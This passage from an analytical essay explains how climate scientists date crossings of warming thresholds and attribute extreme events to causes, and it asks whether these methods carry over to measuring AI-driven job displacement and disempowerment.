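| Share of all adults in work | −0.2 points | 1.5 points | 7.5 | 5 years |

None of them needs a window close to 20 years, but one shorter than 12 months would usually be a mistake because hiring is seasonal.

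When a change is over within a few years, a 20-year average confirms it late and can also misdate it. Suppose that an occupation has long employed 100,000 people, loses 8,000 jobs a year for five years and then stays at 60,000. Yearly employment is more than 10% below its original level in the second year, but the latest 20-year average does not reach 90,000 until the seventh, two years after the decline ended. Midpoint dating then puts the crossing more than two years before the first job was lost. With a threshold of 30%, confirmation comes in the 17th year, and midpoint dating puts the crossing after the decline had ended. These dates are wrong because a window's average matches the value at its midpoint only if the change is roughly linear across the whole window.

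The business cycle is the main reason to average employment data. It affects them much as El Niño affects temperatures, but its swings are larger relative to the trend and last longer. Recession years come in clusters, so the independence assumption fails badly, and the five years in the table's last row are probably too few. Averaging over part of a cycle may remove very little of the swing. If the cycle is perfectly regular, an average over half of it can keep up to 64% of the swing, while an average over the whole cycle removes it. Real cycles are irregular and can last more than a decade, so a window long enough to cover one brings back much of the delay that a shorter window was meant to avoid.

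How much this matters depends on the size of the threshold. An ordinary recession can't explain a 40% fall in clerical employment over five years, so a 12-month average is enough. But one recession could lower the share of adults in work by two points without any lasting change. For a threshold that small, the author has to average over a full business cycle or choose a less noisy indicator, such as the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. Using the gap removes only part of the cycle's effect, because recessions don't hit all occupations equally.

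Climate scientists can also estimate r and σ from a record of more than 170 years, while someone writing a question about AI has to guess the future trend. If displacement accelerates, a window that suited the first years will be too long for the later ones. For a large fall in a single occupation, a reasonable default is to use a 12-month average as the first signal and a three-year average to resolve the question. The three-year average runs about one year behind a steady trend, so the deadline should allow for that lag and the time statisticians take to publish.

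Nobody can yet calculate an averaging window for disempowerment because there is no long record of it. If researchers build such a record, its noise may well follow the political calendar. For example, how often ministers overrule an AI system's recommendations could change with each new government. An average would then have to cover more than one government before a fall in that rate was good evidence of a lasting decline.

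## Estimating the present level without waiting

The second half of a 20-year window arrives too late for anyone who wants to know today's warming level. Faster methods replace the missing years with an assumption, a forecast or a model. What they try to isolate is easier to see if one splits each year's temperature into parts, as Thorne and colleagues do:

observed warming = response to human influence + response to natural influences + internal variability + measurement error

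Realised warming, measured as a 20-year average, is human-induced warming plus the effects of natural influences (mainly volcanoes and the sun) and any internal variability that has not averaged out.

### Lines, forecasts and smoothing

The simplest method is to fit a straight line to recent years and read off its value at the end of the period instead of the middle. Copernicus extends a recent trend to estimate when the world will reach 1.5°C of warming. In January 2026, the European weather centre that runs Copernicus said the world could reach that level before 2030, a decade earlier than predicted in 2015, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

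If warming is steady, the end of the line has none of the shortfall of a trailing average. It is less certain than the middle, however. For N independent years with noise σ:

random error at the end of the line = σ√((4N − 2)/(N(N + 1))), or roughly 2σ/√N

With 20 years of data and σ = 0.1°C, the random error at the end of the fitted line is about 0.04°C. That is twice the random error of the 20-year average, but less than the 0.06°C total error of the best short average. The method fails when the rate of warming changes within the fitted period. For example, a single line through the whole record since 1850 typically misses the 20-year average by 0.13°C.

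In 2023, Richard Betts and colleagues proposed averaging the latest ten years with a forecast for the next ten. Average warming for 2016–2025 was 1.26°C. If the following decade is 0.27°C warmer, the 20-year average is about 1.40°C. The forecast covers only half of the 20 years, so a 0.1°C error in it changes the estimate by 0.05°C, or about two years of warming.

The forecast can start from the current state of the ocean or come from longer climate projections. The choice of emissions scenario hardly matters over ten years, since three scenarios gave results within 0.02°C of one another. A large volcanic eruption or slow swings in the ocean could matter more. Leon Hermanson, who supplied forecasts to Thorne and colleagues, notes in a comment on their preprint's discussion page that one Atlantic swing lasts 60 to 80 years in models, so ten years are unlikely to average it out.

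Other methods smooth the temperature record without a climate forecast. In local regression, the analyst fits a short line or curve and gives the nearest years the most weight. With a Kalman filter, the analyst works one year at a time, predicting the next temperature from the current estimate of the underlying level and then moving that estimate part of the way towards the measured temperature. The move is smaller when the measurements are noisier. Some researchers also subtract the usual effect of El Niño before they look for a trend.

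### Isolating the human contribution

For the yearly Indicators report, Forster and colleagues estimate human-induced warming with three methods. The most transparent is the Global Warming Index. A simple climate model converts records of greenhouse gases, air pollution, eruptions and solar activity into two temperature curves, one for human and one for natural influences. A regression then finds the multiples of the two curves that best fit the observed record:

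observed warming ≈ a × human curve + b × natural curve

Human-induced warming in a given year is the regression coefficient *a* multiplied by the human curve's value for that year. The second method, regularised optimal fingerprinting, also uses regression, but its curves come from large climate models run with all influences and with natural influences alone. The third, kriging for climate change, is a Bayesian method that starts from the range of warming histories in climate models and gives more weight to those that agree with the observations.

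Forster and colleagues average the three central estimates and choose a range wide enough to cover the uncertainty of all three methods. They estimate that human-induced warming was 1.37°C in 2025, with a range of 1.1 to 1.7°C. At 0.27°C per decade, the remaining 0.13°C takes about five years, so they expect warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030. That date is very uncertain. At the same rate, the lower end of the range would reach 1.5°C around 2040, and the upper end would have passed it around 2018.

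One advantage of these methods is that an especially hot year moves the estimate by only about one year's worth of warming, because the regression draws on the whole record. The climate scientist Gareth Jones objects on the discussion page that the kriging method is circular as a way of establishing cause. It assumes that the observed record is interchangeable with the simulated response to past influences, so it can't show that those influences produced the warming. His objection has less force against the method's estimate of the level, which largely agrees with the Global Warming Index.

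### When realised and human-induced warming differ

During much of the last century, natural influences changed the temperature by more than 0.1°C for decades at a time. After another cluster of volcanic eruptions, realised warming might stay below 1.5°C for several years longer than human-induced warming. A country could then cite the lower figure as evidence that it had more time to cut emissions.

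Thorne and colleagues would publish both figures, since people have to adapt to the warming that occurs, whatever caused it. Annika Högner, Verena Kain and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner reply on the discussion page that the UN climate convention defines climate change as the human-caused part, so the Paris limit can only mean human-induced warming. They fear that two official figures would confuse policymakers. Their reading seems better for judging whether states have kept to the treaty, but questions about a reservoir or a harvest also have to take into account a volcanic cooling that lasts five years.

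### Testing the methods on past crossings

Thorne and colleagues tested 71 versions of these methods by hindcasting, which means applying a method to past data without the later observations and then checking the result. Each method had to estimate a centred 20-year average from observations that stopped at the midpoint of the 20 years. In HadCRUT5, this average passed 0.5°C in 1985 and 1.0°C in 2010.

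The team discarded every method with a typical error of 0.06°C or more, which left 40. Of these, 56% dated the 0.5°C crossing to within a year and 78% to within two. For the 1.0°C crossing, 46% were within a year and 70% within two, and most methods dated it too late. Methods that join past years to forecasts looked outstanding at 1.0°C, but at 0.5°C several versions were three years late or two years early. If the team had tested only the 1.0°C crossing, it would have overrated these methods.

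The success rates also somewhat overstate how reliable the methods are. The team chose the 40 methods for their fit to the same record that contains both crossings, and two crossings are a small sample.

A method may also do well on the past only because warming has been fairly steady since the 1970s. The team therefore tested the methods on simulated futures, where the later temperatures are known. Warming levels off near 1.5°C in one simulation, after strong emission cuts, and accelerates in another. Methods that assume a linear trend overstated the warming in the first and reported crossings late in the second. Only 24 methods kept their typical error below 0.06°C in both.

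The last test used 60 simulations with randomly timed eruptions, based on the ice-core record of past eruptions. The 20-year average crossed 1.5°C as early as 2027 or as late as 2052, depending on the simulation. For this test the team relaxed the limit to 0.077°C, and 13 methods passed. At the original limit, only one of the methods for realised warming would have passed. None of the 13 was good at estimating both realised and human-induced warming.

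The team then combined seven methods of estimating realised warming, giving more weight to those with smaller errors. The table shows how often the combined estimate dated the 1.5°C crossing correctly in simulations.

| Simulated future | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming accelerates | 55% | 85% | 100% |
| Emissions roughly on their present course | 56% | 85% | 99% |
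| Warming levels off near 1.5°C | 21% | 39% | 76% |
| Random eruptions | 30% | 54% | 88% |

The estimate's temperature error is three or four hundredths of a degree in each of the first three futures. The dates are less accurate in the third because the error in a date is roughly the error in the level divided by the rate of change. When warming has almost stopped, an error of a few hundredths of a degree can shift the date by many years.

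### The estimate for 2024 and the referees' objections

Thorne and colleagues estimated warming at the end of 2024 by applying the seven methods to 100 plausible temperature histories, which they assembled from many datasets. They estimated realised warming at 1.40°C, with a 95% range of 1.23 to 1.58°C. Two other methods gave 1.34°C for human-induced warming, with a range of 1.18 to 1.50°C. In 67 of the 700 combinations of method and history, realised warming had already crossed 1.5°C.

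Most of the uncertainty comes from the poorly measured nineteenth-century baseline, and much less comes from the missing future years. When the team assumed that the world had warmed by exactly 0.7°C between 1850–1900 and 1981–2010, the estimate of realised warming became 1.36°C, and its range shrank to 1.32–1.41°C. None of the pairings then crossed 1.5°C. The team suggests that the parties could restate the limit, for verification only, as a smaller rise above 1981–2010.

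In July 2026, two anonymous referees recommended only minor changes, and the journal's page lists the authors' final response as the next step. Ribes (2026), in *Review of the manuscript by P. W. Thorne, J. M. Nicklas, and co-authors*, also supports publication but questions the target of the tests. Aurélien Ribes developed the kriging method with colleagues and is a co-author of the Indicators report, so he has a stake in how such methods are judged, but his objections don't depend on it.

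Ribes objects that a centred average depends on the future. A volcanic eruption in 2032 would lower the realised warming of 2026, although nothing that happened in 2026 would have changed. He also considers the choice of 20 years fairly arbitrary. He prefers the forced response, which is the average over many possible courses of the weather under the same human and natural influences. Researchers can estimate it for a single year, and later events don't alter it.

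Ribes also points out that the hindcasts tested methods for estimating human-induced warming against a measure of total warming. This mismatch could decide which methods passed, because the absence of a major eruption in recent decades may have changed temperatures by about as much as the 0.06°C limit. He also asks for a comparison over the same recent years, because some methods were tested on more of the difficult early record than others. These points weaken the ranking of the methods more than they weaken the estimate of about 1.4°C, because Forster and colleagues put human-induced warming at nearly the same level.

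### What a first hot year implies

Two studies from early 2025 instead examined what the first breach of 1.5°C implies about the long-term level. Bevacqua and colleagues began with thresholds the world had already passed, from 0.6 to 1.0°C in steps of 0.1°C. For each threshold, the first single year above it fell inside the first 20-year period whose average reached it. They then checked 1.5°C in up to 26 climate models, after excluding those whose past warming did not match observations. With emissions close to those under current policies, the first year above 1.5°C fell inside the 20-year period in every model. With strong emission cuts, this happened in about three-quarters of the models.

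The result depends on a strong trend and small swings from year to year. In an idealised experiment with 20,000 artificial temperature series, the probability fell to 50% only when warming slowed to about a fifth of its recent rate after the first hot year.

The crossing comes at the midpoint of the 20-year period, not at its start. If 2024 can be any year of the period, the midpoint can fall anywhere between about 2015 and 2034. So even a 99% probability that 2024 falls within the period is little help in judging whether the crossing has happened.

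The other study, *Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach of Paris Agreement threshold* (Cannon, 2025), makes a bolder inference from June 2024, the twelfth month in a row at or above 1.5°C. Alex Cannon looked for the first such run in each of 26 simulations and compared its date with the date when the centred 20-year average crossed 1.5°C. In most simulations, the average had crossed well before the run. Macao News reports a resulting probability of 60 to 80% that the world had already passed the limit by June 2024.

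That is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 1.40°C for the end of the year. Part of the gap may come from the data, since Cannon used the Copernicus record, which reads 0.08°C higher than the IPCC method for both 2024 and 2025. Another possible reason is that some of the models run hot, meaning that they warm more in response to carbon dioxide than other evidence supports. Cannon gave these models less weight, but weighting cannot make up for influences that the simulations leave out, including the 2022 Tonga eruption and the 2020 rules that cut sulphur pollution from ships. If such influences helped cause the twelve hot months, a similar run in a model is not a good guide to the real world. Cannon acknowledges this, and Eos' *We're about to reach the Paris Agreement limit if we haven't already* reports that the researchers on both studies stressed that they had not shown that the limit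 had been breached.

Later evidence is mixed. According to the Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Why 1.5°C warming arrived early* (2026), the first year above 1.5°C came three to seven years earlier than most models predicted, and only the models with the fastest near-term warming got the timing right. If those models are also right about the trend, an early crossing is more plausible. But Forster and colleagues found that 2025, at 1.39°C, was typical for the current level of warming. If the long-term level had already passed 1.5°C, 2025 would have been at least 0.1°C below that level. This evidence is weaker in the Copernicus data, where 2025 was at 1.47°C.

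A 2026 study by Foster and Rahmstorf suggests that the crossing is near but has not yet happened. They removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from five datasets and found warming of 0.35°C per decade since 2015, according to *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*. Starting from 1.37°C in 2025, warming at that rate would reach 1.5°C in 2029, only about a year earlier than at 0.27°C per decade, so the dispute over how much warming has accelerated has little effect on the estimated date. Subtracting El Niño is less reliable for detecting the crossing itself. In tests by Thorne and colleagues, a version of this method was sometimes wrong by more than 0.3°C.

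### Whether AI outcomes allow such estimates

A real-time estimate deserves trust if it rests on a tested model of the near future and its method has dated past crossings correctly. Estimates of AI displacement meet the first condition poorly. Statistical agencies publish ten-year employment projections by occupation, so someone could combine past and forecast years as Betts and colleagues did. This works for the climate because past emissions and the ocean's slow response largely determine the next decade. Nothing comparable determines how capable AI will be in a few years or how quickly firms will use it.

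Suppose clerical employment has averaged 10% below its baseline for two years, and credible forecasts for the next two years range from 10% to 40% below. The four-year average would then be between 10% and 25% below, so the choice of forecast determines whether a 20% threshold has been crossed. A question that resolved on such an average would also reward people for guessing the official forecast. Real-time estimates can still help forecasters set their probabilities, but a question about displacement should resolve on observed data.

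The second condition is easier to meet, though only in part. We have no established series of past crossings caused by AI, but earlier technologies reduced employment in many occupations, including typing and telephone operation. Researchers could take the employment records for these occupations, hide the later years, and measure how late a proposed rule would have reported a lasting fall of 10, 30 or 50%. They would also have to include occupations that shrank in a recession and then recovered, or the test could not reveal false alarms. It is better to test several thresholds than one because the results can differ, as they did at 0.5 and 1.0°C. The test would check whether the rule can distinguish a lasting decline from noise, but it would not validate a forecast of AI displacement, which may proceed much faster than those earlier declines.

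As in climate science, the slower the change, the less precisely a crossing can be dated. If an estimate of employment is off by one percentage point, the estimated crossing date is off by about ten weeks when employment falls five points a year, but by two years when it falls half a point a year. An author should therefore avoid setting a threshold near a level where the decline might stall. Under the early-warning rule, the first year below a threshold is informative for an occupation that shrinks quickly and steadily, but for total employment it may only reflect a recession.

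Disempowerment meets neither condition. No tested model predicts how much influence people will have in five years, and nobody can run a hindcast until historians agree on which past losses of influence count as crossings. Experts can still estimate the present level, but nobody knows how large their errors are. If they recorded their estimates and evidence every year, researchers could at least compare the estimates with any later data.

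## Attributing single events and diffuse harms to a cause

People have warmed the planet by about 1.37°C, but a particular heatwave might have happened without that warming, since there were hot summers before industrialization too. It is similarly hard to tell whether AI caused a bank clerk to lose a job in 2026, because banks were letting clerks go long before they had AI. Climate scientists address this problem by comparing how likely the event is in the actual world with how likely it would have been in a counterfactual world without the cause.

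### The 2003 heatwave

The method began when Allen (2003), in *Liability for climate change*, asked whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. A year later, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, applied the idea to a summer whose heat had killed tens of thousands of people. They took the average summer temperature over a large part of Europe and chose a threshold that no year since 1851 except 2003 had exceeded. They then compared climate simulations with and without human influence and concluded that this influence had very likely (with more than 90% confidence) at least doubled the risk of such a summer.

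The blog post *European Heat Wave* (Inkstain, 2004) quotes them as calling it "an ill-posed question" whether climate change had simply caused the heatwave, because almost any such event might have occurred by chance in an unmodified climate.

Later accounts agree on the factor of two as a lower limit but differ on the best estimate. Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives a factor of 4, with a range of 2 to 10. Oxford University's *Conclusions of Stott et al, 2004, study of the 2003 European heat-wave* gives 6 to 10. It adds that the model divided Europe into squares about 250 km wide, so the result holds only for seasonal averages over large areas.

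Two formulas express such results. If p₁ is the probability of the event with the cause and p₀ the probability without it, then:

probability ratio = p₁/p₀

attributable fraction = 1 − p₀/p₁

Suppose a heatwave has a 10% chance of occurring in any year in today's climate and would have had a 1% chance without human influence. The probability ratio is 10, and the attributable fraction, which the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) calls the fraction of attributable risk, is 0.9. If human influence doubles the risk, the fraction is 0.5.

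### How a rapid study works

Public interest in a disaster fades within weeks or months, while academic papers often take a year or more. World Weather Attribution (WWA), a group of scientists, therefore developed a standard procedure that it can complete quickly. WWA's *Pathways and Pitfalls in extreme event attribution* says the main lesson from its first two dozen or so studies was that the attribution itself is only one of eight steps.

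The team first decides whether an event is worth studying, mainly by how much harm it did. It then defines the event by choosing a variable, an area and a number of days. The third step is to fit a statistical distribution to past observations and let it shift with global temperature. For heat extremes, the centre of the distribution, μ, usually follows:

μ = μ₀ + αT

Here T is global warming and α is how much local extremes warm per degree of it. Today's value of T gives p₁, and the pre-industrial value gives p₀. This method uses only observations, so it can show that extremes have changed along with global temperature but not why. New irrigation or cleaner air nearby might have contributed to the local trend.

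The team next checks which climate models reproduce the region's seasons and the spread of its extremes, and discards the rest. It runs the same calculation on the models it keeps and combines the results with those from the observations. It also examines who was exposed to the hazard and why they were vulnerable, then writes a summary for the public.

WWA's study of the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 found that warming had a modest effect on the hot, dry and windy weather that helped the fires spread. It found that such weather now occurs about once in 17 years and that 1.3°C of global warming had made it about 35% more likely. The probability ratio is therefore 1.35 and the attributable fraction about 0.26. Without that warming, the same weather would occur about once in 23 years. Eight of the eleven models also showed an increase, which supports the direction of the change more than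 its size. The result concerns only the weather, since warming did not ignite the fires or determine where people had built houses.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

Even with an agreed probability ratio, people can disagree about whether warming caused an event, because they use the word "cause" in different senses. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, separate two of them. The probability of necessary causation (PN) is the chance that the event would not have happened without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficient causation (PS) is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the event, given that neither occurred. Under two assumptions:

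PN = 1 − p₀/p₁

PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

PN is another name for the attributable fraction. To see where both formulas come from, imagine 1,000 summers that each run twice, once without human-caused warming and once with it. At the probabilities used above, 10 summers have a heatwave without the warming and 100 have one with it. If warming never prevents a heatwave, those 100 include the 10 that would have had one anyway. The other 90 have a heatwave only because of the warming, so PN is 90%. Those 90 are among the 990 summers that had no heatwave without warming, so PS is only about 9%.

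One assumption, monotonicity, is that the cause never prevents the event. The other, exogeneity, is that nothing in the system under study determines whether the cause is present. Hannart and colleagues illustrate exogeneity with a barometer. Low air pressure both lowers the needle and brings rain, so rain is more likely after the needle falls, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. Climate simulations avoid this problem because the modeller sets the greenhouse gases from outside. If exogeneity holds but monotonicity does not, the formulas still give minimum values for PN and PS.

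Whether the probability of necessity (PN) is enough, or the probability of sufficiency (PS) is also needed, depends on the question. If someone fires a gun in an apparently deserted place and hits a person a kilometre away, PN is high because the shot was almost certainly necessary for the injury, but PS is low because such shots hardly ever hit anyone. Courts care about necessity, and in a civil case they ask whether PN exceeds one half, which corresponds to a probability ratio above 2. A government that wants to know whether continued emissions will keep producing heatwaves also needs PS.

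Hannart and colleagues chose values from within wide ranges for how often a summer like 2003's occurs: once in 125 years with human influence and once in 1,250 without it. With these values, the probability that emissions were necessary for the event (PN) is 90%, but the probability that they were sufficient (PS) is only 0.7%. If the event is instead defined as at least one such summer in 200 years, its probability is about 80% with human influence and 15% without it, which gives a PN of 81% and a PS of 76%. That calculation applies the 2003 climate to all 200 years. Allowing for the cooler early decades would lower both values, and PS could fall substantially.

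The distinction also answers an objection by the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth, who argued that every event has many causes and so nobody can attribute a single event to carbon dioxide. The objection works only if a cause must be both necessary and sufficient, and hardly anything people ordinarily call a cause is both.

### Damage traced to particular companies

More than twenty years after Allen's question, two studies in *Nature* extended attribution to individual emitters. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille et al., 2025) examined 213 heatwaves reported between 2000 and 2023 and the emissions of 180 large fossil fuel and cement producers. Warming had made the median heatwave about 20 times more likely in 2000–2009 and about 200 times more likely in 2010–2019. Together, the 180 producers accounted for about half of the heatwaves' increase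 in intensity. Each producer's emissions alone were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in the pre-industrial climate.

*Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) extended attribution to economic losses. Callahan and Mankin ran a simple climate model with and without one company's emissions, converted the difference in global temperature into changes in extreme heat in each region, and estimated the resulting losses from the past relation between extreme heat and economic growth. For Chevron, they estimated losses of $791 billion to $3.6 trillion over 1991–2020. The range is wide because the uncertainty in each step carries over to the next.

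Both studies count the emissions from fuel that customers burned, so someone still has to decide how much of the blame belongs to the seller. They also assume that if the company hadn't sold the fuel, nobody else would have. That is a reasonable convention for dividing responsibility among actual emitters but a poor prediction of what the oil market would have done.

### Disputes over the method

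Critics point out that the result depends on how the team defines the event. In a simplified example, a region's summer temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C, and warming moves the curve up by 1.04°C. A town in the region warms by the same amount, but its temperatures vary twice as much.

| Event (average summer temperature above the old mean) | p₀ | p₁ | Probability ratio | PN | PS |
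|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region at least 1.0°C hotter | 16% | 52% | 3.3 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Region at least 2.3°C hotter | 1% | 10% | 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Region at least 3.3°C hotter | 0.04% | 1.1% | 26 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Town at least 4.7°C hotter | 1% | 3.6% | 3.6 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

The warming is the same in every row, but the ratio varies from about 3 to 26. A team that wanted a dramatic headline could choose a large region and a high threshold. A fixed procedure limits this freedom by requiring the team to define the event before calculating the ratio, and to base the definition on what caused the harm. Two honest teams may still define the same heatwave differently.

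Another weakness is that teams study disasters that happened, so they miss the cold spells and frosts that warming prevented. The share of studies that find a human influence therefore can't be read as the share of all extreme weather that people have made worse. WWA does publish studies that find little human influence, such as its 2021 finding that natural variability largely explained the lack of rain behind a food crisis in southern Madagascar. Quilcaille and colleagues reduced the selection problem by working through a disaster database instead of picking events, but the database under-reports heatwaves in poorer countries.

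Models also simulate heat much better than hail, tornadoes or short cloudbursts, which are too small for most models to represent. Discarding poor models helps only if some good ones remain, and sometimes scientists should report that they can't give a number. They also can't test the final probability ratio the way forecasters check thousands of predictions against the weather that followed, because nobody observes the world without the cause. They can test only parts of the analysis, such as how well a model reproduces past extremes.

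*Attribution of climate extreme events* (Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd, 2015) proposed a different method, now known as the storyline approach. It takes the weather pattern as given and estimates how much its effects changed because of warming. A storm might have followed the same track in a cooler world but carried less moisture and dropped less rain. This avoids the need to simulate how often rare weather patterns occur, which models do poorly. But it can't show whether such storms have become more frequent, and it misses any effect of warming on the patterns themselves.

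A record event may be weaker when it is simulated again in a cooler climate, even if warming did not strengthen the original. The event set a record because many conditions happened to match, so almost any disturbance may weaken it. Researchers can check for this by also simulating the event in a warmer climate. If it is weaker there too, the comparison with the cooler climate may not reflect warming.

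The two approaches can appear to contradict each other when they don't. One team called the Russian heatwave of 2010 mainly natural, while another found that the record would probably not have occurred without warming. Otto and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, showed that both could be right, because the first team examined the heatwave's size and the second its probability. Similarly, in the table's third row, warming supplies less than a third of the 3.3°C but makes the event 26 times more likely. The storyline answer is often more useful for harm that depends on the extra degree, such as heat deaths, while the probability ratio is more useful to an insurer setting a premium.

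### How economists estimate AI's effect on jobs

Economists who study AI and employment also need a world without the cause, and most of them use occupations that AI affects less. The best-known example is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who use payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They rank occupations by exposure to AI and divide them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure follows directly:

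1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the study finds no widespread displacement across the economy.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the 19% as a descriptive fact, not an estimate of AI's effect. Exposed occupations differ from the others in many ways, including education. When the researchers allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, a related estimate, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. They can't tell which figure is closer to AI's effect. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, allowing for education removes part of the effect they want to measure.

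The gap also moved before ChatGPT existed. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 left exposed occupations below their earlier position. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the AI explanation. One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began eight months before ChatGPT's release. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the estimate, but the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

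A more serious concern is that the sample over-represents large firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a national survey, with a range that includes zero. The divergence among young workers is probably real, because it has kept widening and government data show a similar pattern, but its size nationwide is much less certain.

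The French evidence suggests that the answer depends strongly on the comparison. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compares both occupations and firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that by March 2026 permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer hires a year in exposed occupations. But total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

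These results are compatible because fewer young people also left permanent jobs, with departures down 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, and because young people are only part of a firm's workforce. The French figure of 28% refers to new contracts, while the American 19% refers to the number of people in work, so the higher French figure isn't evidence of a larger effect.

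A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring in Canada. Hiring of young people had also fallen in the comparison group, jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a more general cause. Banque du Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* also finds little sign of a large effect, but reports hints that some people have more trouble finding work in exposed occupations.

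### Whether attribution carries over to AI

Attribution requires a defined event, a credible estimate of how likely the event would have been without the cause, and a cause that does not itself depend on the outcome. AI displacement can meet the first condition, only partly meets the second, and usually fails the third.

Less exposed occupations are an imperfect stand-in for a world without AI because workers move between occupations. Suppose two groups of occupations would each employ 1,000 people without AI. AI removes 100 jobs from the exposed group, and half of the people affected find work in the other group. The exposed group then has 900 workers, 14% fewer than the other group's 1,050, but AI has reduced its employment by only 10% and total employment by 2.5%. Such moves could be inflating the American gap. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2% in the sample,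 because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss.

Knowing the share of job losses caused by AI also doesn't establish why one person was dismissed. Suppose 6% of an occupation's workers lose their jobs in a year and 4% would have done so without AI. The attributable fraction is one third. If nothing distinguishes the workers, a court that requires a probability above one half rejects every claim, although a third of the claimants are right. If 9% lose their jobs instead of 6%, the fraction is 56%, and the court accepts every claim, although 44% of the claimants would have lost their jobs anyway. Likewise, simulations of the 2003 heatwave attribute about 506 of 735 heat deaths in central Paris to climate change, but nobody can identify which deaths those were.

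The one-third figure also relies on both of Hannart and colleagues' assumptions, which are doubtful for a firm. A company that is losing customers may cut staff and buy AI for the same reason, so its AI use, like the falling barometer, may accompany the job losses without causing them. AI can also save a job by keeping a company in business. If this second problem were the only one, one third would still be a minimum for PN, but when firms choose AI because of their circumstances, the formula doesn't guarantee even a minimum.

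A storyline is more useful for a single dismissal. An investigator would take the firm's lost contracts and budget as given and ask which of the person's tasks AI took over, when, and whether the firm still needed someone for the rest. The employer's announcement isn't enough, because firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they made for other reasons, according to DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). Much of the harm may also involve no dismissal. In the American data, young people's departures from exposed jobs did not rise, and the gap came from reduced hiring. The people affected are applicants who weren't hired, and most of them will never know that AI played a part.

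Attributing displacement to particular AI companies would be even harder. If one developer had never existed, most of its customers would have bought a similar system from another. Removing any one developer from the analysis would therefore show only a small effect, even if all of them together had displaced millions of people. The studies of oil companies avoid this problem by dividing up the emissions that occurred and ignoring substitution. A court could likewise divide displacement by market share, but that would only share out the costs without showing that any one company had made the difference.

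The comparison group may not last either. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were already using generative AI in early 2026. Once AI affects every occupation, the gap between exposed jobs and other jobs measures only how unequal the effect is. If AI cut employment by 30% in exposed jobs and by 20% everywhere else, exposed jobs would be only 12.5% below their peers, a smaller gap than today's 19%, even though far more people would be out of work.

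Climate scientists have never had a region to use for comparison whose atmosphere lacks the added carbon dioxide. They use physical models to estimate what would have happened without it, but economists have no model of the labour market that has passed comparable tests. The best substitute is to collect comparisons while some firms still lack AI. For example, a bank could introduce an AI system in a randomly chosen half of its branches a year before the rest. Random selection would satisfy exogeneity within the bank, but the comparison would miss the effects on competitors and on wages elsewhere.

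A forecasting question about displacement should therefore resolve on a published gap or a fall in employment, and include the words "because of AI" only if it names the estimate that will decide the answer. It should also specify how the figure is calculated, because a question about "the American study's headline figure" would have changed meaning partway through. Earlier versions of the study led with regression estimates of 13% and then 16%, while the latest leads with the simpler comparison, which gives 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026.

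For disempowerment, attribution works best on small decisions. A benefits office could withhold the AI system's recommendation in a random tenth of cases and compare how often officials refuse a claim with and without it. Both p₁ and p₀ would then come from real cases, which is never possible for a heatwave. But the comparison would measure only how much the system influences officials in that office. To tell whether AI has reduced citizens' influence over the state, researchers would need to compare the whole country with the same country without AI, which they cannot observe.

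## Calibrated language for claims about causes and crossings

A warming estimate or an attribution study usually ends in a probability. Scientists who assess such work for governments then have to put the result into words for people who will never see the calculation. The IPCC gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for this. The version behind its two latest assessments comes from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, and it has two scales. The likelihood scale ties words to probabilities:

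| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. "About as likely as not" means the evidence points to a probability near one half, and authors must not use it to say they don't know.

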